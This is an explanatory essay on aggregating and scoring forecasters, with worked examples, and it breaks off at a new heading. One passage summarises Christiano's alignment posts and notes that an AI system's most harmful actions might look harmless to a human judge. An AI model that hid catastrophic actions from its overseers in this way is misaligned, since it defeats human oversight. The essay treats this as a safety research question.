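Using the median instead of the mean helped more reliably than training the weights. In February 2021, Ohio's data showed a spike in deaths that officials later reassigned to earlier weeks, and the forecasts that followed differed by orders of magnitude. If four teams predict 100 deaths and a fifth predicts 10,000, the mean is 2,080 and the median is 100. The median protects against a faulty forecast, but it also discards a correct forecast that differs from the rest, such as the Karlen-pypm forecast at the start of the Delta wave.

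### The best ten of 274 bots

Choosing advisors by record worked much better in the FutureEval tournament, which the forecasting platform Metaculus runs for AI forecasting programs (bots). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 per question against the professionals, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

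On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −12.08 therefore means the bots gave the outcome about 89% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much.

In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus picked the ten bots with the highest total scores on about 200 questions that the professionals would not answer. This kept the comparison fair, because picking them by their scores on the shared questions would have put some bots on the team by luck. Metaculus then combined the bots' answers without weights, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The summer result is just as fair if Metaculus followed the same procedure.

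In the spring, the professionals' questions were also a random sample of each week's questions for the bots, so the two sets came from the same months and covered the same subjects, such as Tesla's first-quarter deliveries. The bots earned their records in the same period in which those records were used, so conditions couldn't change in between. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, by contrast, had to use scores from past weeks to choose weights for future weeks, when the epidemic might have changed course. FutureEval is therefore good evidence for selecting advisors by record while conditions are stable, but it can't show how well the same ten bots would do after a change.

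The record was also more useful for excluding weak bots than for ranking the good ones. In the spring, the top ten bots' scores were too close to tell them apart, and teams of two to ten bots did about equally well. Accuracy fell as weaker bots joined the team, and levelled off at around 50. When conditions are stable, a listener could use whatever record exists to remove clearly bad advisors, then weight the rest equally.

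### Pushing the average away from 50%

Some forecasters adjust an average of probabilities after calculating it. Suppose two analysts start by giving a minister a 50% chance of resigning. One reads a leaked letter, and the other hears that the minister's staff are looking for jobs. Each clue alone justifies raising the chance to 70%, so the analysts' average is 70%. But someone who knew both clues should put the chance above 70%.

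If the clues are independent, each multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they raise even odds to (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%. *Extremizing* makes this correction without knowing what the clues are, by raising the odds of the average to a power a greater than 1:

new odds = (p / (1 − p))ᵃ

With p = 70% and a = 2, the result is again 84%. The Good Judgment Project extremized its forecasters' averages in the IARPA tournament.

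The correction assumes that each advisor has evidence the others lack. If both analysts read the same letter, 70% is already the right answer, and raising it to 84% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23. When the evidence partly overlaps, the best power is between 1 and 2. A group that answers many similar questions can estimate that power from past outcomes.

In a new regime, past outcomes are a poor guide to the right power, because advisors who usually have different sources may all be relying on the same few early reports or the same historical comparison. The formula also assumes that everyone started from 50%. Suppose the analysts had started from 90%, because ministers in such trouble nearly always resign, and each had then found an independent reason to go down to 70%. Combining both reasons gives about 38%, but extremizing would still give 84%. For familiar questions,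 the usual rate of such events provides the starting point. When there is no such rate, it is safer to leave the average alone unless the advisors can say where they started and what evidence each has.

### Errors that every advisor shares

Averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions. If n advisors each have error variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the plain mean has an error variance of

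v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With v = 4 and ρ = 0.5, one advisor has a variance of 4, the mean of ten has 2.2, and the mean of a thousand has 2.002. Adding advisors can't bring the variance below vρ, which is 2. Wang and colleagues note that overlap is normal, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and much of the same information.

Advisors' errors may be much more correlated on a new question than they were on old ones. Imagine ten AI weather models trained on the same four decades of data. On ordinary days their errors might be nearly independent, so averaging would work well. But if all ten tend not to predict temperatures above those in their training data, they may all forecast about 39°C on the 42°C day, and the average would be about 39°C too. The superforecasters also shared their errors about AI in 2022, so taking the group's median didn't remove them. In the COVID-19 Forecast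 Hub, every ensemble that Ray and colleagues tested tended to overshoot at the peaks, whether or not its weights were trained.

The best protection is to include advisors who would be wrong for different reasons. Ray and colleagues suggest grouping similar forecasters and using one representative forecast from each group. If five AI models trained on the same data predict 39°C and a physics-based model predicts 42°C, the mean of all six forecasts is 39.5°C, while the mean of the two groups is 40.5°C. Grouping avoids counting one source of information five times, but someone has to decide which advisors belong together, and an error common to both groups would remain.

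### When to report the spread

For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the mean equals the advisors' average squared error minus the *spread*, which is the average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean. For forecasts of 39°C and 42°C, the mean is 40.5°C and the spread is 2.25. If the actual temperature is 41°C, the advisors' average squared error is 2.5 and the mean's is 0.25. If it is 44°C, the advisors' average is 14.5 and the mean's is 12.25. Averaging removes 2.25 both times, but in the second case most of the error remains because both forecasts were too low.

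The mean is a good summary when forecasts are scattered around a common centre and a small error does little harm, but a poor one when advisors disagree because they have different explanations of what is happening. The two epidemiologists made matching early forecasts, but one expected about 30% of the population to be ill at the peak and the other expected less than 5%. The average, about 17%, is a peak neither expects, and a hospital that prepares for it will probably have far too few beds or far too many. The mean can also hide a danger when forecasts fall on both sides of a threshold. If the weather office opens cooling centres at 41°C, it would keep them closed on a mean forecast of 40.5°C, even though one of the two models predicts 42°C.

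Some methods of combining forecasts hide this kind of disagreement even when they report a range. Suppose one model gives a range of 38–40°C and the other 41–43°C. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends, as the Hub's mean ensembles did, gives 39.5–41.5°C. That range is as narrow as each model's own and excludes both models' best guesses. A *mixture* instead gives half the probability to each model's full forecast. It covers 38–43°C and puts little probability on the gap between the two ranges.

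Ray and colleagues point out that a mixture shows more uncertainty when forecasters disagree, but is also more vulnerable to extreme forecasts. Screening those out would be risky, because at times only one or two models correctly predicted exponential growth.

Anyone reporting the spread should also explain why the advisors disagree. The hospital planner's advisors disagree because no one knows how long patients stay infectious, and reporting only the average of 17% would hide that.

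## Scoring advisors before the answer is known

The hospital planner's two epidemiologists disagree about how long patients stay infectious, and the planner can't score their answers until the data arrive. But the planner can give them other questions with known answers, ask them to predict each other's forecasts, or check whether each one's probabilities are consistent with each other. All these methods score the epidemiologists on something the planner can observe now.

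### Seed questions and the classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of this kind in the late 1980s and called it the classical model. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory has used it for volcanic hazards, and the World Health Organization for the sources of foodborne disease. It has five steps:

1. An analyst writes *seed questions* from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or soon will.
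2. For each seed question and for the real question, every expert states a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile.
3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score and an information score, based on the seed questions.
4. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.
5. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities on the real question.

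The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true value should fall in the outer bins 5% of the time each and in the inner bins 45% of the time each. The analyst measures how far the expert's results are from these shares:

G = 2n · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here n is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in bin i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a G at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A higher score is better, unlike with the Brier score.

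The information score is higher when an advisor gives narrower ranges. For each question, the score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that lies in bin i. The plausible range extends slightly beyond the most extreme answers.

Suppose the planner asks three epidemiologists ten seed questions about how long patients with earlier diseases stayed infectious. The plausible range is 0 to 20 days, and the calibration cut-off is 0.05.

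| Expert | Typical quantiles (days) | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 10, 16 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 62% |
| B | 8, 10, 12 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 38% |
| C | 9, 10, 11 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

C gives the most precise answers, but C's ranges contained only four of the ten true values when they should have contained about nine. If A, B and C put the chance that patients with the new disease stay infectious for more than a week at 30%, 60% and 90%, the weighted answer is 41%, while equal weights would give 60%.

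Overconfidence like C's is common. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. The best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's, and in seven studies even the best expert scored below 0.05. In a companion paper, *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate.

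### Do the weights predict anything?

In 32 of the 33 studies, the weighted combination had a higher product of calibration and information than an equally weighted one, but Colson and Cooke calculated this on the same seed questions that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to earlier comparisons of this kind because they judged the method by its own formula, and because good results on the seed questions may not carry over to quantities those questions don't cover.

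The decision analyst Robert Clemen had raised a similar concern in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. The weighted combination did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended his test and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they expanded the sample to 40.

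Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to the weighted combination. Suppose a coin has come up heads and tails equally often. One expert always gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. If the weights depend on how probable each expert's forecasts made the results, both experts get half the weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the forecast for heads rises to 68%. That forecast is then scored on the removed toss, a tail, which it gave only a 32% chance. The same thing happens whichever toss is removed, so over ten tosses the test gives the results a probability about 87 times lower than the 50% forecast did.

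Colson and Cooke therefore held out 20% of each study's seed questions at a time and averaged the results over every possible split. The weighted combination did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it doing better so often would be about 0.001. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier analyzed 62 studies, and their results also favored the weights. The weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of the predictions they tested.

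This is fairly good evidence that the weights measure something real, but the advantage comes from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, the weighted combination scored about twice as high as the equally weighted one on information but only about three-quarters as high on calibration. A planner who mainly fears an extreme outcome might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

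Good results on the seed questions used to set the weights also didn't guarantee good results on other questions. In a study labelled San Diego, the weighted combination did much better than equal weights on those seed questions but worse on held-out ones, however many questions the researchers used to set the weights. The method tended to work best when the panel had at least one very well-calibrated expert.

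Critics have also objected that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, meaning experts may be able to improve it by misreporting their beliefs, as *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) notes. Colson and Cooke answer that the full weight, with its cut-off, rewards honest reporting in the long run, but ten seed questions are far short of a long run.

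### When a seed question is close enough

Held-out seed questions come from the same set as the rest. The true answers to the real questions rarely become known, so tests on held-out questions mainly show that success on some seed questions predicts success on others. Whether it also predicts success on the real questions depends on how the analyst chose the seed questions.

Seed questions should expose the mistakes an expert could make on the real question, and sharing its subject doesn't guarantee that. A useful check is to list those mistakes and ask whether the seed questions would reveal them. The planner's epidemiologists have to estimate an infectious period from a few weeks of patchy data. Good seed questions would therefore show them data from the first weeks of past outbreaks and ask for the infectious period that researchers later established. Questions about the number of hospital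 beds in the region would test a different kind of knowledge. Even the best seed questions would miss an error that arises only with the new disease, for example because people without symptoms can spread it.

More seed questions make the scores more reliable, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that answering them takes experts' time. Time is less of a problem with AI systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models on the MMLU-Pro exam. Accuracy was 85.85% with five seed questions per subject and 87.42% with fifty. A steadier "global" version of the weights scored 86.52% with five and 86.78% with fifty, so it was more accurate only in the five-question test.

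Ten seed questions can also provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Suppose four of them are about the same unusually mild flu season, and all four true values fall below an expert's 5% quantile. If the other six are split evenly between the two middle bins, the expert's calibration score is 0.008, below the planner's cut-off. If the analyst instead counts the four flu questions as one, leaving seven in total, the score is 0.68. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score in this way.

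Removing a single seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. An analyst can check whether this affects the combined answer by recalculating it with each question left out in turn, and with each group of related questions left out. If the answer changes a lot, weighting the experts equally is probably safer.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Seed questions don't reward anyone for working hard on the real question. *Reciprocal scoring* is meant to reward that work on questions whose answers come very late or never, such as how many lives a rejected policy would have saved. The organizer recruits forecasters with excellent records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median.

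Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate the incentive with three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. In their simplified version, the forecasters win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree on any of these numbers, none of them gains by being the only one to change.

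Bob and Charlie no longer benefit from the lazy answers if they know that one member of the group always does the work, and if everyone believes that careful people will reach the same answer. That belief may be least justified when a question is new, as with the planner's two epidemiologists, who are both careful but disagree.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about outcomes less than four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The next table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so a more negative number is better.

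| Group | Error of best guess | Error across all quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two groups with real incentives were about equally accurate in their best guesses, but the group paid to match the panel was slightly worse across all quantiles. The questions were short-term and of a familiar kind, so people could reasonably expect superforecasters to be close to the truth.

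Karger and colleagues then tried the method on a new disease. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how 13 possible US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of their judgments, such as the low rankings for contact tracing and for bans on gatherings of more than 50 people, agreed with later research. Their highest-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, had weaker support in several later studies, though those studies mostly examined looser orders.

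The forecasters also predicted total US deaths, which, unlike the effects of rejected policies, later became known. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Nobody could have told from their similar policy rankings that they would underestimate deaths so badly.

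A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But anyone who finds it must also convince enough teammates to move the team's median. In a survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the average difference was only about 15%.

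In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict another team's forecasts, for long-range questions, including threats to humanity's survival. This gives forecasters a reason to work on questions that would otherwise offer no reward for accuracy. But it relies on forecasters' past records to assure everyone that the other team will forecast the new question well.

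### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The standard example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in that state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes if Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. Suppose also that everyone knows these percentages and, before thinking about the question, considers both possibilities equally likely.

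1. Someone who leans toward yes treats that as evidence. By Bayes' rule, this person gives a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, that Philadelphia is the capital. The predicted share of yes answers is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.
2. Someone who leans toward no gives a probability of only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, that Philadelphia is the capital, and predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.
3. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%.

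Yes gets 60% of the answers, but people expected it to get 73%, so the rule correctly chooses no. Weighting the answers by confidence would not always give the right answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which the votes and everyone's confidence are identical but the correct answers are opposite. The questions can be distinguished only by people's predictions of how others will answer.

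They tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the art questions, majorities were too reluctant to call a work expensive. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting the price above $30,000, while a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected much of this bias by accepting the high price when about 25% of professionals chose it.

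The rule helped to find people who already knew the answers to these questions. It could help on a new question if a few advisors understand what has changed and realize that most others don't. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

### How both methods can reward a shared mistake

Suppose the central bank with the new target uses a phrase that used to come before an interest-rate cut but now comes before a rise. Of 100 analysts, 80 expect a cut, and on average the analysts predict that 75 will expect one. Because more analysts expect a cut than predicted, the surprisingly popular rule wrongly chooses a cut.

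Reciprocal scoring would do no better. If each team's median probability of a cut is 80%, an analyst who has understood the change and believes the probability is 10% will score best by reporting 80%. The incentive to hide the lower estimate grows as the analyst becomes more certain that the others have missed the change.

Neither method uses the actual interest-rate decision, so if nearly everyone has learned from the same old regime, the scores won't reveal the mistake. The surprisingly popular rule gives a well-informed minority a better chance. If the 20 analysts who expect a rise had understood the change, and people had expected only ten such answers, the rule's answer would have been a rise. But the result would have been the same if those 20 had all believed a false rumour that was more widespread than people realized.

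### Checking whether probabilities fit together

A listener can test a single advisor without knowing any outcomes by asking several logically related questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the forecaster must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the forecaster gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

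*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions by how much money someone could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that no one else can win. The forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a given party wins. Someone who sells the forecaster one contract on each party collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever party wins, making a profit of 20 cents.

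The contradiction also guarantees a worse score than necessary. Whichever party wins, the squared gaps are 0.16 for the winner and 0.36 for the loser, or 0.52 in total. Saying 50% for both would give 0.50 either way, so we know before the election that the forecaster could have scored better.

A forecaster who says 90% and 10% passes the consistency check. But if the second party wins, the squared gaps add up to 1.62, about three times the total for the inconsistent forecaster. Consistency only requires the probabilities to describe some possible world, which may be very different from the actual one. The planner's two epidemiologists each use a coherent model, so both would pass every check even though they predict very different peaks.

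Failing a check doesn't prove that an advisor is worse than its rivals either. Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating a board with no pawns shouldn't change who is winning, but in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Evaluations became more consistent as the program searched further ahead, but some contradictions remained.

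Contradictions are still useful for comparing forecasters. Paleka and colleagues tested language models with ten kinds of consistency check and found that models that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, but other checks were poor predictors of accuracy. The models ranged from small to large, which can inflate such a correlation, so the checks may be less useful for choosing between two strong advisors. The researchers also built a program to remove certain contradictions from forecasts, but this did not make the forecasts more accurate.

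Evidence on newer models is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested understand mutually exclusive and nested events. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that a GPT-5.1 forecaster still contradicted itself when it answered related questions separately, without seeing the others. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to roughly 20 percentage points more or less than 100%.

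Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing the forecasts.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Contradictions left? |
|---|---|---|
| A language model with no special training reconciles the forecasts | 4.0% worse | None |
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | 2.8% better | None |
| A specially trained model also reads the forecaster's reasoning | 9.3% better | Some |
| The same method without the reasoning | 2.7% better | Some |

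The repair that produced the most accurate forecasts left some contradictions in place, while one that removed them all made the forecasts worse. Most of the improvement from the trained model depended on reading the reasoning. A listener who finds a contradiction would probably do best to ask the advisor for the reasons behind both answers and find out which is weaker.

A listener can apply consistency checks to the new question itself, whereas seed questions always require a judgment about whether success on one kind of question carries over to another. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, and researchers can score them today.

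### Two experts and a novice

The methods so far require an organizer with time and several cooperative advisors. Often a listener simply has two experts who disagree, and doesn't know enough to judge the subject directly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that such a novice might use:

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. Agreement from other experts.
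3. Assessments of the two experts by people who can judge their expertise, including formal credentials.
4. Evidence of the experts' interests and biases.
5. The experts' track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has for judging experts. A novice can't check today whether a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130 is right, but anyone there on the day can. A novice can therefore recognize expertise by seeing someone's predictions repeatedly come true. When there are no such predictions for a new kind of question, some of the other evidence loses value too.

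**Credentials.** Goldman argues that we can trust credentials because experts with verified records train and certify others. If those records come from an old regime, so does the credentials' authority. Experts' informal opinions of each other may be even less reliable. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, experts' rankings of each other were negatively correlated with measured performance in a few studies of the classical model, though data on this are sparse.

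**Agreement from other experts** has similar limits. Suppose an expert is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is correct. If the expert says yes, a novice should multiply the odds of yes by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A second, equally good expert who reaches the same answer independently raises the factor to 16. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the factor stays at 4. Goldman shows that agreement also adds nothing when it comes from someone who repeats the first expert's view only 40% of the time, as long as that chance is the same whether the view is true or false.

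In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument doesn't always hold. If the novice doesn't know how good the first expert is, a follower might add evidence, since careful people may have had good reasons to follow that expert. On a new kind of question, though, those reasons probably include the expert's record on earlier questions. The 80% in the example is a track record too, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for the new question.

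**Interests and biases.** A novice can still consider experts' interests and biases when their track records are missing. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts would profit from a particular answer, that is a reason to trust the other more, even on a question nobody has faced before. This helps less when both experts have something to gain or when a whole field has the same bias. An expert without a financial interest may still be wrong.

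An advisor's arguments are probably the most useful evidence on a new question, because they can cover what has changed. A novice may not understand the technical details but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority* and treats it as an indirect sign of expertise, but he warns that speed and polish may only show skill at debating.

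The planner can learn more from the epidemiologists' arguments by asking each what they expect to see soon if they are right. One thinks patients stay infectious for ten days on average, and the other thinks two. They might agree that repeated tests on the first 50 patients would show whether most people are still infectious after five days. Before the results arrive, each can write down the share of patients they expect to be infectious at that point. That gives the planner a seed question about the new disease, and the answer may come before the hospital has to commit its beds.

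## Choosing an action when mistakes cannot be undone

If the test results don't arrive in time, the hospital has to commit its beds based on advice that nobody has been able to check. How serious that is depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the hospital could correct it later.

### When learning from mistakes is affordable

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Filtering junk mail is an example. When spammers change their methods, the filter makes more mistakes for a few days, users report them, and the developers retrain it. Christiano argues that distribution shift does little harm in such cases because the system eventually adapts and its mistakes in the meantime matter little.

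His goal for a low-stakes system is that its total loss, compared with an ideal system, should be at most on the order of

ρ · k · √T

Here ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from a result, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose a mistake costs at most $1, the delay is ten decisions and there are a million decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula then allows a total loss of $10,000, or one cent per decision. For a single decision that could cost $100 million, it allows a loss of $100 million or more, so, like the regret bounds for Hedge, it provides no useful guarantee for a single round.

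Minor mistakes can still add up to a disaster if nobody recognizes them. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin such a world gradually if people didn't understand what each step did.

Christiano's earlier post *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) addresses the high-stakes case. It defines a catastrophe as something so bad that we can't accept it even once. A system therefore can't be left to learn by causing one, so Christiano proposes that it learn from imaginary catastrophes. A second program searches for situations in which the system would act catastrophically, a judge confirms each example, and the system trains on it before meeting anything similar in reality.

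This approach assumes that some way of acting avoids catastrophe whatever happens, and that the judge can recognize a catastrophic action. Christiano warns that a human judge may fail to recognize one from a powerful system, because the system's most harmful actions might look harmless. The judge also has to assess situations that have never occurred, so a good record on ordinary cases is not enough to qualify someone as a judge.

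### One release, two ecologists

Suppose a pest is damaging an island's crops, and the government could release a foreign beetle that eats it. Nobody could remove the beetles afterwards. Ecologist A expects them to eat only the pest, which would gain the island $10 million. Ecologist B expects them to destroy the native insects that pollinate the crops, which would cost $100 million. Both have good records, but neither has made a forecast about a similar release. The government therefore gives each a 50% chance of being right.

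In millions of dollars, the expected value of a release is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

Doing nothing has a value of 0, so the government should not release the beetles. If its credence in A were p, releasing them would be better than doing nothing only if 10p were greater than 100(1 − p), which means that p must exceed 100/110, or about 91%. The government only has to decide whether its confidence in A is above that threshold, without working out which ecologist is right.

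For the duty officer in the heatwave, the cautious choice is to open the cooling centres. Suppose opening them means a loss of 10, and keeping them closed on a 42°C day means a loss of 100. If opening them prevents the whole loss of 100, the officer should do so whenever the chance of 42°C is above 10%. The physics-based model predicts 42°C, and the AI model's better scores on ordinary days over one year are a poor reason to put the chance below 10%.

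Both calculations assume that one of the advisors is right. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that decision theory starts from a list of everything that might be true and does not cover possibilities missing from the list. Such possibilities can change a close decision. A government that is 95% confident in A would expect a release to gain 4.5. It might then allow a 5% chance that something neither ecologist has thought of, such as a plant virus carried by the beetles, would cause as much damage as B predicts. Its credence in A's outcome would fall to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and doing nothing would become the better choice.

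### What a pilot is worth

The government could first test the beetles in a sealed greenhouse for $1 million. Suppose the test is 90% reliable, which means that it favors the right ecologist 90% of the time, whichever one that is. If the government releases the beetles only when the test favors A, the expected value is

0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −1.5

The test isn't worth running, because no result could justify a release. Even a result in A's favor would raise the government's credence in A only to 90%, just below the 91% it needs. With a 95% reliable test, the expected value is

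0.5 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 1.25

The test is worth running if it is more than about 93% reliable. But its reliability is also estimated from a track record. The government would need about 290 past tests with known outcomes to measure a 95% success rate to within 2.5 percentage points, and those tests would have involved other species.

Two weaker tests can be better than one stronger test. Suppose the government runs a 90% reliable test, and pays for another of the same kind only if the first result favors A. If the tests make independent errors, two favorable results raise the odds on A to 81 to 1. The plan has an expected value of 2.05, which is higher than that of the single 95% test. The advantage disappears if both tests miss the same problem. A second greenhouse that also lacks the island's most vulnerable insects would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

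### Choosing without probabilities

The 50% credences in this example come from ignorance, and some decision theorists would rather not use probabilities here. Manski describes two rules that don't need them. *Maximin* chooses the action with the best worst outcome. *Minimax regret* chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the payoff of the best available action minus the payoff of the action taken. Regret here compares actions in one decision, whereas regret in the theory of expert advice compares a listener with the best advisor over many rounds.

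| Action | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 90% reliable test, then follow it | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| 95% reliable test, then follow it | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |

The figures for the tests are averages over their possible results. Minimax regret leads to the same choices as expected value did. The beetles should not be released untested, the 90% test is not worth running, and the 95% test is.

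With two actions and two possibilities, minimax regret always selects the same action as expected value when each possibility is given a probability of one half, because both rules compare the possible gain with the possible loss. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes a more general case, in which a clinician knows only a range for the probability that a patient is ill. Minimax regret then selects the action with the highest expected value at the midpoint of the range.

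Suppose the government could say only that A's chance of being right is between 85% and 99%. The midpoint is 92%, so minimax regret favors a release. Maximin uses only the 85% figure, so it rejects the release. In a similar comparison between an existing policy and a proposed one, *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds that maximin always keeps the existing policy, regardless of the evidence.

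Minimax regret and expected value can disagree when there are more than two options. If the greenhouse test were 92% reliable, its largest regret would be 9, so a government using minimax regret would run the test rather than do nothing. But the test's expected value at even credence would be −0.4, so a government that maximized expected value would not run it.

Minimax regret also doesn't depend on how confident anyone is in A or B, as long as both remain possible. That is sensible if the confidence comes from a track record that doesn't cover the question, but it discards useful information if the confidence comes from good evidence about the beetle.

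A more serious criticism is that adding an option nobody would choose can change what the rule recommends. Suppose a supplier offers a more aggressive beetle that would gain 120 if A is right and lose 1,000 if B is right. The largest regret is now 110 for the original beetle, 120 for doing nothing and 1,000 for the new beetle. Minimax regret therefore recommends releasing the original beetle, whereas before the new offer it recommended doing nothing. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) says such reversals are very widespread under the rule. It also reports that Stoye has found eight axioms that together imply minimax regret, so anyone who rejects the rule has to reject at least one of them.

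The rule can also recommend choosing at random. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that when either of two actions might be better, minimax regret always randomizes if randomizing is allowed. Here it would mean releasing the beetles with a probability of 1/11, which lowers the largest expected regret from 10 to 9.1. This is hard to recommend, because the small improvement comes with a 1 in 11 chance of an irreversible release. Randomizing is easier to justify for a medical treatment, where it can mean treating one patient in 11 and learning from the results.

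Minimax regret is useful when several models fit the evidence and nobody can rank them. Manski and two colleagues applied it to climate policy, treating each credible climate model as possibly correct because researchers have not been able to identify a best model from past climate data.

### When waiting is costly

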